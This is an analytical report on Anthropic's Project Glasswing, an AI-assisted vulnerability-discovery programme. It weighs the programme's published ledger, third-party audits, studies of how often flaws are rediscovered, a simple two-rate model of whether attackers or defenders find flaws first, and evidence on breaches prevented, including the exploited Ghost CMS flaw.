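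Cornelißen's own site, by contrast, runs a small AI-assisted search for flaws in 15 open-source projects. Every finding gets a second check and a reproducible demonstration before a maintainer sees it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 findings. The search is far easier to manage than one of 680 projects, and the figures are self-reported, but they suggest that maintainers will fix most of what they receive when the reports are few and well supported.

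### How serious the flaws are

Claude rates its findings as more serious than the people who check them do. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 were real, but rated only 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) high or critical. In September, Garrity compared ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, while the maintainers had put 51.3% there.

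Echo's analysis of 27 early CVEs gives a similar result on a smaller scale. Mythos rated eight of the flaws critical, but only one of those ratings held. One of the other seven flaws was in Temporal Server, a program that runs long sequences of tasks for other software. Mythos described it as letting an attacker control the workflows of other groups on the same system, but Anthropic's dashboard now lists its severity as low.

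Maintainers' ratings are imperfect too, because they exist only for flaws a maintainer chose to rate, usually in a published advisory, and those flaws may differ from the rest. Garrity adds that the ledger omits the metrics behind each score in CVSS, the standard system for rating severity, so outsiders can't work out why Claude's ratings run high. But the outside firms and the maintainers both lowered Claude's ratings substantially, so any count of serious flaws based on those ratings should probably be cut by around two fifths. Anthropic made this kind of adjustment itself in May, when it projected that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 open-source flaws Claude had rated serious would turn out to be serious.

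### What the ledger proves

Below the dashboard's totals, Anthropic publishes a ledger of the individual findings it has reported or plans to report. The ledger had 7,349 entries in November. Most of the flaws are still secret, so an entry starts out as little more than a cryptographic hash of the details.

1. Anthropic writes a structured document about the finding. It includes the project, the location of the flaw, the description, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings and a fingerprint of the code that demonstrates it.
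2. It runs the document through SHA-3-512, a function that turns any text into a short string. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the text, and changing one character of the text produces a completely different string.
3. It publishes the string. When the disclosure window closes, it also publishes the document.
4. Anyone can then run the document through the same function and check that the two strings match.

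A match proves that Anthropic had that exact text when the string first appeared in public, so Anthropic cannot wait for someone else to publish a flaw and then claim to have known about it already. This will help decide who found a flaw first.

This proof is limited, however. The "date committed" on each entry comes from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the date the hash was published. Only the publication date is firm, and Anthropic had published just two large batches by September. A matching hash also does not show that the flaw is real, that nobody else knew about it or that anyone fixed it. Labels such as "fixed" are separate claims by Anthropic, which outsiders have to check against the project's code or advisories. The roughly 30,600 candidates outside the ledger have no public hash.

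Anthropic can also withdraw an entry before revealing it, and outsiders then never learn what it contained. Withdrawn entries stay visible in the list, so the company cannot quietly delete its mistakes. By November it had withdrawn 419, but a reader cannot tell how many of those were wrong, how many repeated a known issue, and how many got a new hash because Anthropic had edited the details.

### Reconciling VulnCheck's audits

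VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity audited the ledger in June, September and November, and his figures often look far worse than Anthropic's. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and promotes its products at the end of its audits, which may explain some of the sharper wording. But most of his individual numbers match what Anthropic published, and the disagreements are mainly about what the numbers mean.

The largest gap is in the number of fixes. Garrity's 217 is the number of ledger entries that Anthropic has marked as fixed, while the dashboard lists 629 flaws patched upstream. The two figures also differed in September, when the ledger had 202 and the dashboard 421. Anthropic does not explain the gap, and had not replied to Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment when Poireault's article came out. One possible reason is that Anthropic marks an entry as fixed only when it publishes the details.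 This would fit the fact that Garrity could count the projects behind the 202 fixed entries in September, since Anthropic names a project only once the disclosure window has closed.

Whatever the cause, 217 is almost certainly too low a count of fixes. VulnCheck's own list has 442 CVEs, and maintainers usually publish a CVE together with a fix. Garrity's most striking claim is that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. That matches the ledger's labels, but the dashboard shows an increase of 208 fixes. This is still few compared with 12,000 new candidates, though it shows that work on fixes had not stalled.

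Anthropic deserves criticism because its public record does not match its summary. Outsiders can confirm the 217 entries and the published advisories, but they have to take Anthropic's word for many of the remaining patches. In June the ledger also lacked CVE-2026-4747, a FreeBSD flaw that Garrity describes as the only CVE in the original Glasswing announcement. The dashboard's list now includes it.

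The number of duplicates rose from two in September to 1,654 in November, but this is poor evidence that other people are finding the same flaws. (Garrity's table has 1,670, though the rest of the audit uses the lower figure.) VulnCheck presents the rise as a sign that others are finding the flaws while Anthropic waits, but Anthropic's ledger defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Flaws that somebody else had already reported are listed as "withdrawn". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) adds that the earlier ledger labelled its two entries "merged", so the two counts are not directly comparable.

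Anthropic's figures show that it had been sending maintainers the same bug more than once. In early October it said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports, but the November dashboard lists only 3,225. Anthropic explains that many reported findings were duplicates, which it stopped counting. Adding the 1,654 duplicates to the 3,225 gives 4,879, which suggests that most of the duplicates were among the unchecked reports. If so, about a third of those reports were repeats, and maintainers had to find that out themselves.

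Without duplicates and withdrawals, the ledger's count of flaws Anthropic has reported is only four fewer than the dashboard's total. Poireault splits the remaining 5,276 entries into 4,866 reported, 193 not yet reported and 217 fixed. The reported and fixed entries add up to 5,083.

The 442 CVEs are about 0.5% of the 93,450 published in 2026. That share is a fair measure of how much Anthropic's credited findings add to the public record, but it leaves out flaws that partners found and fixed in their own products. Counting identifiers can also overstate the number of flaws. The dashboard lists 733 identifiers, but its 230 CVEs and 503 GitHub advisories overlap, and some findings have two CVEs, such as a FreeBSD flaw listed as both CVE-2026-5398 and CVE-2026-6386. Three projects, wolfSSL, FreeRDP and LibreOffice, account for more than a third of the public CVEs.

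### The partners' 129,000

Anthropic credits Glasswing with 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, far more than any count on the dashboard. That figure covers April to July, according to The Hacker News. Anthropic counted another 5,500 from its own open-source scanning between April and October, which is consistent with the dashboard's 6,009 confirmed flaws over a slightly longer period. More than 33,000 of all these flaws were rated high or critical.

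Anthropic took the partner figures from a survey that only some partners answered. It therefore called the count a likely underestimate and expected "the true impact to be at least five times higher". This estimate comes after the number of serious flaws, so it could mean more than 165,000 serious flaws. If it refers to the total instead, it means more than 600,000 flaws of every kind.

Either reading requires an assumption about the partners who did not answer. Glasswing had about 200 members after June, so a multiplier of five would fit a survey of about 40 partners if those partners were typical. But organisations that found many flaws were probably more likely to answer, which would make the multiplier too high. Anthropic has not said how many partners answered, what they meant by "verified", who rated the severity, or whether it removed duplicates when several partners found the same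 flaw in a shared component.

Other evidence makes the general scale believable. In May the network company Cloudflare said it had found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, 400 of them high or critical. That is one in five, close to the survey's one in four, and Cloudflare considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Vendors also seemed to be shipping fixes. Palo Alto Networks' latest release had over five times as many patches as usual, Microsoft expected its monthly number of patches to keep growing, and Oracle said it was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Since these companies fix their own code, they have probably patched a larger share of their flaws than the open-source maintainers have.

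Nobody outside the programme can check how many of the 129,000 flaws the partners have patched, because Anthropic has not published the figure. Only Glasswing's open-source scanning has a public patch rate, and it accounts for about 4% of the verified flaws that Anthropic claims.

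## Estimating which patched flaws would have been found and fixed anyway

Even if all 629 patches on Anthropic's dashboard are real, another researcher might have reported some of those flaws a few weeks later, in which case Anthropic saved only a few weeks. Other flaws might have gone unnoticed for ten more years. A patch counts in Glasswing's favour only if the flaw would otherwise have stayed open for longer, or if an attacker would have found it first. Telling these cases apart requires an estimate of rediscovery, which is when someone else independently finds the same flaw. For more than twenty years, security researchers have argued about how common rediscovery is, at first because some of them doubted that looking for flaws did any good.

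### The old dispute over whether finding flaws helps

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a workshop paper of 2004 that a journal published in 2005, compared two histories of the same flaw. If a friendly researcher finds it, the maintainers publish a fix, and attackers who read about the fix break into machines that nobody has updated yet. If an attacker finds it first, there is also a period of secret attacks before someone notices and the public phase begins. A researcher who reports a flaw therefore brings on the public phase for certain. One who keeps quiet risks both phases, but only with probability p, the chance that an attacker finds the flaw independently. Reporting lowers the expected cost of break-ins only if

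p × (secret cost + public cost) > public cost

If p is 10%, for example, the secret phase would have to cost more than nine times as much as the public one.

Rescorla tried to estimate p from a US government index of known flaws. If researchers were using up a limited stock, they should have found fewer flaws in a given version of a program as it aged. Rescorla saw no convincing decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. Rescorla also pooled 1,391 flaws in a way that probably exaggerated the decline. The fitted curve gave an average wait of 48.6 months before someone found a given flaw, or about a 22% chance of discovery in a year. Rescorla puts the half-life of a flaw at about 2.5 years in one passage and 3.5 in another, while the curve implies 2.8. Even with the most favourable figures, Rescorla could not show that finding and publishing flaws was worth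 the effort.

The estimate assumed that researchers find flaws in no particular order, so one person's discovery does little to predict what the next person will find. A mailing list member objected that experience suggested the opposite, and Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study.

*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) looked for cases in which people had independently found the same flaw. Microsoft sometimes credited several people with reporting a flaw, and Ozment used their public reports and emails to check whether they had worked separately. Of the 182 flaws with a credited reporter between 2002 and 2004, 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders before the patch came out. This is probably an undercount, because Microsoft may not have recorded every later report. Ozment considered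 such overlaps unsurprising because researchers use similar tools, search the same small security-critical parts of a program, and all look for a new type of flaw once someone has described it.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), then re-examined whether the supply of undiscovered flaws shrinks as people find them. They dated flaws in the operating system OpenBSD from its source-code history, which is more reliable than the index Rescorla used. Reports of flaws that were present at the start of their 7.5-year study fell from 58 in the first half to 28 in the second. They estimated that researchers had found 67.6% of these old flaws by the end, although finding half of the reported ones took at least 2.6 years. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and also found that OpenBSD had become more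 secure.

So finding and fixing flaws probably reduces the number left, at least in a project that works hard at security. But these studies can include only reported flaws. The OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic announced in April 2026 had been in the code since about 1999. It was there for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and nobody reported it for two decades afterwards.

### How often two people find the same flaw

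In 2017 two studies gave very different rediscovery rates. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a study by the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, covers 207 flaws and their exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. In a typical 90-day period, other people found and published 0.87% of the flaws that the group was keeping secret. The rate was 5.7% over a year and 40% over all 14 years. The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years.

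These numbers do not fit a single constant rate. If flaws stay secret for 6.9 years on average and the risk of exposure never changes, about 13% should become public in their first year, not 5.7%. The 6.9 years comes from a curve fitted to how long flaws survived, while the 5.7% is a median over many one-year intervals. RAND also counted a flaw as rediscovered only when it became public, so an attacker who found it and kept quiet would not appear in the data. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* made a similar point at the time, and added that the dataset was small and possibly unusual.

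*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and found that two different parties had reported 340 of them (12.7%) to the software's developers. The rate was 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL, 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

These are the corrected figures from October 2017. The July version had rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it included repeat reports by the same person and duplicates that Google's own testing system had generated. Lawfare's *What You See Is What You Get* also withdrew the team's attempt to apply the rates to flaws that the US National Security Agency keeps secret.

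One critic, the security blog CyberSecPolitics (2017), had examined the July data and objected that the Chrome collisions came from fuzzers, programs that feed junk input to software until it crashes. Almost all the Android collisions the blog checked were in one media-processing library, and fuzzers had found those too. Herr and colleagues removed the cases in which one party had found the same bug twice but kept those in which two parties had used similar tools, reasoning that attackers can run the tools as well.

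The remaining gap between the two studies is not very surprising. RAND studied a private stock of flaws like one a government might hold for its own attacks, whereas thousands of people search Chrome and Android for flaws, often for cash rewards. However, Herr and colleagues could see a second report only if it arrived before the patch, because few people send one afterwards. Developers' records are also incomplete. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

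| Study | Flaws | What counted as rediscovery | Share rediscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 credited Microsoft flaws, 2002–2004 | A second independent report before the patch | 7.7% |
| Ablon | 207 that a private group collected, 2002–2016 | Publication by someone else | 0.87% in 90 days, 5.7% in a year |
| Herr and colleagues | 2,679 in four open-source products, 2009–2017 | A report by a second party | 12.7% (3.5% to 21.9% by product) |

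Rediscovery in Chrome and Android also tended to happen quickly. More than 60% of the rediscoveries made within a year of the first report came in the first month, compared with about a twelfth if the chance were constant. Some of this is because patches ended the counting early for many flaws. But the pattern also suggests that some flaws are easy enough for several people to find almost at once, while others can go unfound for years.

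### What AI discovery has changed

The older figures are for people searching with fuzzers and their own judgement. AI models make searching much easier, so both friendly researchers and attackers should find more flaws. If thousands of people run similar models on the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws, as people running fuzzers on Chrome did. Rescorla's assumption that discoveries come in random order is therefore harder to defend now than in 2004.

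Anthropic's ledger lists 1,654 duplicates, all repeats of Anthropic's own findings. They suggest that separate searches with Claude models often find the same bug, although one search may also have reported a single bug in several places.

Flaws that somebody else fixed first are better evidence. In September, Garrity counted 18 published findings in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. These cases give a rough idea of how quickly friendly finders rediscover flaws. They equal about 9% of the 202 entries that Anthropic had marked as fixed, but under 1% of the roughly 2,300 it had listed as reported or fixed. The 9% figure is probably too high, because Anthropic publishes the details of patched flaws sooner, while the figure under 1% may be too low, because outsiders cannot read most of the entries.

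If Anthropic usually took two months to report a flaw after finding it, which is only a guess, the two shares correspond to rates of about 0.6 and 0.05 a year. The lower rate means an average wait of 20 years. The range is wide, and it could still be missing some cases, because Anthropic checks for existing fixes before it writes a report and presumably drops many flaws at that point. Some of the 18 may also be accidental fixes, made when a maintainer rewrote the code for another reason.

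According to Garrity, the security firm AISLE found an OpenSSL flaw and provided a fix well before Anthropic reported it. In dnsmasq, a small networking program, OpenAI's Codex Security independently flagged the faulty patterns behind four of six flaws that the maintainers later fixed. Garrity expects others to find more of the same flaws as Anthropic's unreported findings get older.

The dashboard's figure of 629 excludes flaws that were fixed before the report. It still includes any flaw that AISLE, OpenAI or a volunteer would have reported the following week, and outsiders can't tell how many of those there were.

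### Can other models find the same flaws?

Glasswing deserves less credit for a patch if a model anyone could buy would have found the flaw. Bruce Schneier, a co-author of *Taking Stock*, thinks the programme owes its reputation to a mistaken belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that this was "just not true". He called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. One of his readers replied that if the data were unavailable, Schneier could not know that the claim was false either.

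The best evidence against Schneier is that Mozilla found ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 using Mythos Preview as it had in Firefox 148 using Claude Opus 4.6. This was not a controlled test, and Mozilla may have spent more time or computing power on the later version, or given the model better instructions. But the earlier search had presumably removed some of the easier flaws, which makes the increase more impressive. So Mythos Preview was probably much better at this work than Opus 4.6. The comparison does not include any other company's models, and it does not show how many of the Firefox 150 flaws Opus 4.6 would have found with more effort.

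Anthropic also cited several outside evaluations in May. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks. The security platform XBOW called it a "significant step up over all existing models" on a test of attacks on websites. Mythos Preview also performed best on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic tests of exploit writing that Anthropic had helped support.

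These results are good evidence that Mythos Preview was better at attacking than its rivals at the time. But Schneier's claim was about finding flaws, and a model can find a flaw without being able to exploit it. His flat denial goes further than the evidence supports, though he is right that outsiders cannot check most of Anthropic's data.

In the same update, Anthropic conceded that many generally available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. If so, the programme deserves the most credit for the flaws that only Mythos could find, but the published figures do not count those separately.

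### A model with two rates

A simple model shows how much the answer depends on rediscovery. Suppose attackers find a given flaw at rate a per year and friendly finders find it at rate d. If friendly finders find it first, the maintainers patch it; otherwise, attackers can use it.

The chance that nobody has found the flaw by time t is e^(−(a + d)t). In each short interval after that, attackers find it with a probability of a times the length of the interval. Adding up the intervals from now until T years ahead gives the chance that attackers come first:

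a/(a + d) × (1 − e^(−(a + d)T))

The first part is the share of races that attackers win, and the second is the chance that anyone finds the flaw within T years. Rescorla's formula used only the second part, with one rate for everybody.

The table applies the model to the 629 patched flaws over one year, with two sets of illustrative rates. The low value of d is close to the rate implied by RAND's average life of 6.9 years (1/6.9 is about 0.145). The low value of a is a guess, since nobody has measured how often attackers find a particular flaw. The high rates represent a world where many people have models like Mythos.

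| What would have happened within a year | Low rates (a = 0.02, d = 0.15) | High rates (a = 0.5, d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers find the flaw first | 1.8%, about 12 flaws | 26%, about 163 flaws |
| Friendly finders find it first | 14%, about 87 flaws | 52%, about 326 flaws |
| Nobody finds it | 84%, about 531 flaws | 22%, about 140 flaws |

With the low rates, Anthropic beat attackers to only about 12 flaws, and most of the patches closed flaws that nobody would have found that year. With the high rates, it beat attackers to about 163, but friendly finders would have found half of the 629 anyway. When friendly finders would have found a flaw, the programme only sped up its discovery, by an average of about six months with the low rates and four and a half months with the high ones.

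The model also updates Rescorla's test. If friends would have found the flaw anyway, the public phase happens eventually, so reporting the flaw early makes little difference to the harm from that phase. Reporting therefore helps if the secret attacks it prevents would have done more harm than the public attacks it sets off on flaws that nobody would have found. With the low rates, the secret phase would have to do about 46 times as much harm as the public phase for reporting to help. With the high rates, reporting helps even if the secret phase does slightly less harm than the public one. If the high rates are nearer the truth, Rescorla's doubt is much weaker than it was in 2004.

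### Where the model is too simple

The model treats a friendly discovery as an immediate fix, but most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unpatched in November. It would be better to define d as the rate at which friends get flaws fixed. If that rate were 0.25 a year instead of 1, and attackers still found flaws at 0.5 a year, attackers would find about 221 of the 629 flaws before friends got them fixed.

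It also gives every flaw the same rates, which the Chrome and Android data contradict. Suppose a third of the flaws are easy to find, with three times the high rates, and nobody can find the rest. The average rates stay the same, but attackers are now first to find only about 69 flaws, because both sides quickly run out of easy ones.

The model also assumes that no attacker already knew about a flaw when Anthropic found it, and that neither side learns from the other. If attackers were already using some of the flaws, the patches were worth more than the model implies. Attackers also read published patches and look for similar mistakes nearby, so a defender's discovery can sometimes help them find another flaw.

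The 629 patched flaws are not a random sample either. Maintainers seem to fix serious flaws first, and these may be the ones attackers most want. But in data that the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd gave to Herr and colleagues, researchers rediscovered the most severe flaws less often than those in the next tier down (16.9% against 28.1%).

### Why the arrival of rival models matters

Neither set of rates is likely to hold for a whole year. The low rates suit the period when few people have a model like Mythos, and the high rates suit the period after such models spread. In the next table, the rates are assumed to jump from low to high on the day rival models become widely available.

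| Rival models arrive | Flaws that attackers would have found first within a year |
|---|---|
| At once | 163 |
| After 3 months | 139 |
| After 6 months | 108 |
| After 9 months | 67 |
| After 12 months or later | 12 |

In June, Anthropic estimated that rivals were 6 to 12 months away. If so, the answer for a flaw found that month could be anywhere from 108 in 629 to 12 in 629. For a flaw found in October, the rivals would be only a few months away.

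A one-year limit also understates the value of a patch, because the flaw would have remained after the year ended. If rivals arrive after 12 months, counting over two years raises the figure of 12 to about 149. Much of the benefit of an early patch therefore comes after rivals arrive, provided the old code is still in use.

Both rates also depend on who gets the rival models. OpenAI's Astra had little effect on either rate at first because OpenAI held it back. A model given only to vetted defenders mainly raises d. An open-weight model raises both rates, but Jack Clark of Anthropic expected open-weight models to lag other companies' models by at least a year.

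The estimate also depends on what would have happened without Glasswing. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept Mythos Preview to itself, the low rates apply until rivals catch up. If it would otherwise have made a general release in April, attackers would have had the model at once, and the high rates are the better guide. The same patches therefore look much more valuable when compared with a general release.

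### What evidence would settle the rates

The friendly rate is easier to measure. Maintainers know when a second person reports a flaw that Anthropic has already reported, and Anthropic knows when it found each flaw. If they published both dates, anyone could calculate how quickly outsiders found the same flaws. Anthropic could also separate the withdrawn entries that someone else had already reported from those it withdrew because they were wrong.

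Another test would be to run generally available models on the code as it stood before the patches, with no hint of where to look, and count how many of the 629 flaws they find. The models' training must have ended before the patches came out, since otherwise the answers might be in their training data. The test would show which flaws other people could have found with the tools they had, but not whether they would have looked.

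The attackers' rate is much harder to measure, because attackers do not publish what they find. Ablon thought the ideal would be to compare several private collections of flaws, but governments and criminals have little reason to share theirs. Companies could instead search their old network logs for attacks that used a flaw before its patch came out. That would give only a minimum for a, because it would miss every attacker who was saving a flaw for later.

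## Estimating how many breaches were prevented

Fixing a flaw is useful mainly because it may stop someone from breaking in. A prevented breach is a break-in that would have happened without the programme and did not. Nobody can observe one, so every count of them is an estimate. The estimate depends on four links between a released patch and an avoided break-in:

1. The organisation installed the patch before an attacker reached it.
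2. An attacker would otherwise have used the flaw against that organisation.
3. The attack would have succeeded.
4. The attacker had no other way in.

The two-rate model in the previous section covers only part of the second link, because attackers who find a flaw may choose not to use it.

### Evidence for each link

Many organisations install patches slowly, even for flaws that attackers are already using. Information Security Buzz relays figures from the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual report on data breaches. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% in 2024, and the median time to fix rose from 32 days to 43. The report covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so it describes the period before Glasswing.

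Attackers often exploit a flaw before an organisation that takes 43 days to patch would have fixed it. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws that the firm added to its own list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. For 191 of them (39%), the first evidence of an attack came before the flaw was published or within 31 days after. For another 148 (30%), it came more than a year after publication, so even a slow organisation had time to patch.

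The distributors who pass fixes on do not seem to cause the delay. Mosk (2026) found in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that Linux distributions, which package other people's software for users, shipped fixes for flaws in the Glasswing firms' software after a median of one day, both before and after the launch. But Mosk could not see when users installed the fixes.

On the second link, attackers use few of the flaws that become public. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) found that the number of newly exploited flaws equaled 1.4% of the CVEs published in the same six months, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. This ratio only approximates the chance that attackers will use a given flaw, because many of the exploited flaws were published years earlier. Mosk followed flaws published since January 2024 and found that attackers had used about 1% of them within three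 months.

The number of published CVEs grew by 45% from one half-year to the next, but the number of newly exploited flaws grew by only 10%. Attackers may have limited time and pick the most useful flaws from a long list. If so, patching one flaw may lead them to exploit the next one.

The third link has the least evidence, since victims rarely disclose failed attacks. Exploiting a serious flaw is often only one step in an attack. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and wrote an exploit that could make a fake bank website look genuine. A thief would still have had to draw customers to the site and move the money without the bank noticing.

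Verizon's figures give a rough upper limit for the fourth link. About 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw and 13% with stolen login details. Even if every exploitable flaw had disappeared and no attacker had switched to another method, 69% of the breaches would still have happened. Many of the other 31% probably involved flaws with patches the victims had not installed, and finding new flaws would not have prevented those breaches.

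Under the two-rate model, attackers would have found between 12 and 163 of Anthropic's 629 patched flaws first within a year. We assume that they would have used half of these, that each would have let them into 50 organisations, that 60% of those organisations installed the patch in time, and that half had no other weak point. The patches would then have prevented between 90 and 1,200 breaches. All of these inputs are guesses, and changing only the number of organisations per flaw from 50 to 700 would raise the range to about 1,300 to 17,000.

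### Why two exploited flaws out of 442 prove little

Critics of Glasswing often cite a different number from VulnCheck, which by 9 November knew of attacks on only two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic, or 0.45%. One is the Ghost flaw, and the other, according to The Hacker News, lets attackers forge a login session in Rejetto HTTP File Server, a file-sharing program.

A low share, even zero, could mean that the flaws were too unimportant for attackers to bother with. It could also mean that Anthropic reported them early enough for users to patch before attackers arrived.

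The exploited share is also too uncertain to show whether Anthropic's flaws differ from others. With two cases in 442, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 1.6%, which includes Garrity's 1.4%. Of the larger group of 1,061 flaws that researchers found with help from any developer's AI, 14 (1.3%) were exploited. VulnCheck's count of Anthropic's flaws was 300 in late September, so about a third of the 442 were added in the six weeks or so before the November audit. For flaws that attackers do use, the median time from publication to known exploitation is longer than that, at 80 days.

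Some evidence suggests the flaws were not simply minor. Of the 300 in September, 180 were rated high or critical. Mosk also looked at the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that each flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days. The average score of the Glasswing firms' flaws did not change after the launch, even though the firms were publishing many more of them. However, early scores are based largely on a flaw's type and other visible features, so they partly measure how dangerous the flaw looks.

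Decoy machines could help separate the two explanations. VulnCheck runs real vulnerable computers, which it calls canaries, and records who attacks them. If attackers try a flaw on the decoys but rarely succeed elsewhere, users have probably patched. If nobody tries it on the decoys, patching is probably not why attacks are rare. The decoys would still miss attackers who would have used the flaw while it was secret but lost interest once a patch came out.

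### When a patch guides attackers: the Ghost flaw

As Rescorla argued, publishing a fix can also cause break-ins, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not updated. Mosk cites earlier research in which attacks on a flaw rose by several orders of magnitude after it was disclosed. Anthropic's policy is to wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing details of the flaw, but patches to open-source software are themselves public.

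The Ghost flaw, CVE-2026-26980, is the best test case among Anthropic's findings. Ghost is a program for running blogs and newsletters. More than 100,000 sites use it, according to SecurityWeek's *Ghost CMS Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Over 700 Websites* (2026). The flaw let anyone read a site's database, including the secret key that controls its articles. Attackers used the key to add code that showed visitors a fake "verify you are human" page and tricked them into running malware. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost* and from *Ghost CMS Mass Compromised via CVE-2026-26980, Now Fueling ClickFix Attacks* (2026) by XLab, the Chinese security team that uncovered the campaign.

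| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 February | Anthropic reports the flaw, and Ghost's maintainers acknowledge it |
| 16 February | The maintainers release a patch |
| 19 February | The flaw becomes public |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing |
| 23 April | A public report describes a hack of the Harvard International Review's site, which XLab later links to one of the attacking groups |
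| 7 May | XLab detects the campaign |
| 10 May | XLab has confirmed 156 hacked sites |
| 17 May | The count passes 700, and XLab identifies a second group |
| 3 June | Anthropic publishes the details of its report |

The flaw was found and fixed seven weeks before Glasswing began. OSV's *GHSA-w52v-v783-gw97* (2026), a public record of the advisory, credits Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who used Claude. Garrity still counted it in July as the one exploited flaw from Glasswing. The case is fair evidence about AI-assisted discovery, but no recipient was involved, so neither the fix nor the attacks show how well Anthropic chose its recipients.

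Anthropic's publication came after the attacks, so it cannot have guided the attackers, but the patch and Ghost's advisory may well have. The patch changed how Ghost put one input into a database query, which showed where the weakness was. XLab blames the hacks on the large number of users who had not updated eleven weeks after the patch. One of the attackers' malware files has a creation date of 16 February, the day of the patch, but this is weak evidence that they were waiting for it. The file was for infecting visitors' computers, not for breaking into Ghost, and its author could have set any date.

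Whether reporting the flaw did more good than harm depends on how likely attackers were to find it anyway. Suppose attackers who found it in secret could have hacked 7,000 sites before anyone noticed, ten times the 700 they did hack. By Rescorla's test, reporting the flaw was then worthwhile if the chance of attackers finding it anyway was above about 9%, since 700/(7,000 + 700) is about 0.09. The 7,000 is a guess, but a secret campaign could have been large because no site would have had a patch to install.

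The case also shows that a patched site may still be unsafe. If attackers stole its key before the update, they can get in until the owner replaces the key. XLab began warning victims on 10 May, but most never replied. By 17 May, one site, bitsy.ai, had removed the first group's code but contained the second group's.

### One bank's stopped transfer

Anthropic's one concrete case of a stopped crime, the $1.5 million transfer at a partner bank, did not involve a software patch, so it cannot support a claim about patches.

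The blocked transfer is also thin evidence of the model's value against fraud. Anthropic wrote that the model "helped to detect and prevent" the transfer but did not describe what the bank's staff and existing checks contributed. The bank might have stopped it with an older model or a phone call to the customer. Anthropic chose the example and did not publish how many frauds the model missed or how many legitimate payments it delayed.

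Partner banks could gather better evidence than the anecdote with fairly little work. Each bank would list every attempted fraud above a certain amount in the year before and the year after it got the model, and record whether it stopped the fraud and which system or person first flagged it. Similar banks without the model would do the same.

### The closest study so far

Mosk's November 2026 paper seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing Glasswing's effect on attacks. It compares 13 firms, the launch partners plus IBM, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms bar from its models. Its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at the Chinese firms after the launch from the change at the Glasswing firms over the same months. The result is the effect of access if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

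Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms published about 120% more flaws, or 36 more per firm each month on top of an earlier 29. The share that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%. This fall doesn't by itself show that attacks were prevented, because the extra flaws alone could have lowered the share. Before the launch, the 13 firms published about 377 flaws a month, and attackers used about 6.5 of them, or 1.7%, within three months. If the firms publish 845 flaws a month and attackers still use 6.5, the share falls to 0.8% with no attacks prevented.

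Mosk concludes that this is mostly what happened. The number of exploited flaws did not change relative to a second comparison group of 26 large firms outside China. The estimate rules out a doubling of attacks, but it is too noisy to rule out a moderate rise or fall. Any effect may also be delayed, because attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the launch. The Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect this early.

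Both comparison groups have problems. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products takes a median of 175 days to appear, while for Glasswing firms it usually appears by the day of publication. In the main study window, only eight Chinese flaws were known to have been exploited within three months, against 59 at the Glasswing firms. The 26 other firms are more similar to the Glasswing firms, but that comparison ends in May because some of them may have joined Glasswing in June. Anthropic also did not name most of the 40 or so other organisations it admitted in April, so a few of the 26 could have had access since then.

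Mosk estimates that an outside researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. Part of that shift may have begun before the launch. But if Glasswing pushed researchers towards other companies' software, it made the comparison firms safer too, and the study would understate Glasswing's benefit.

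Finally, Mosk counts exploited flaws and not break-ins. The Ghost flaw counts once, though attackers used it on more than 700 sites.

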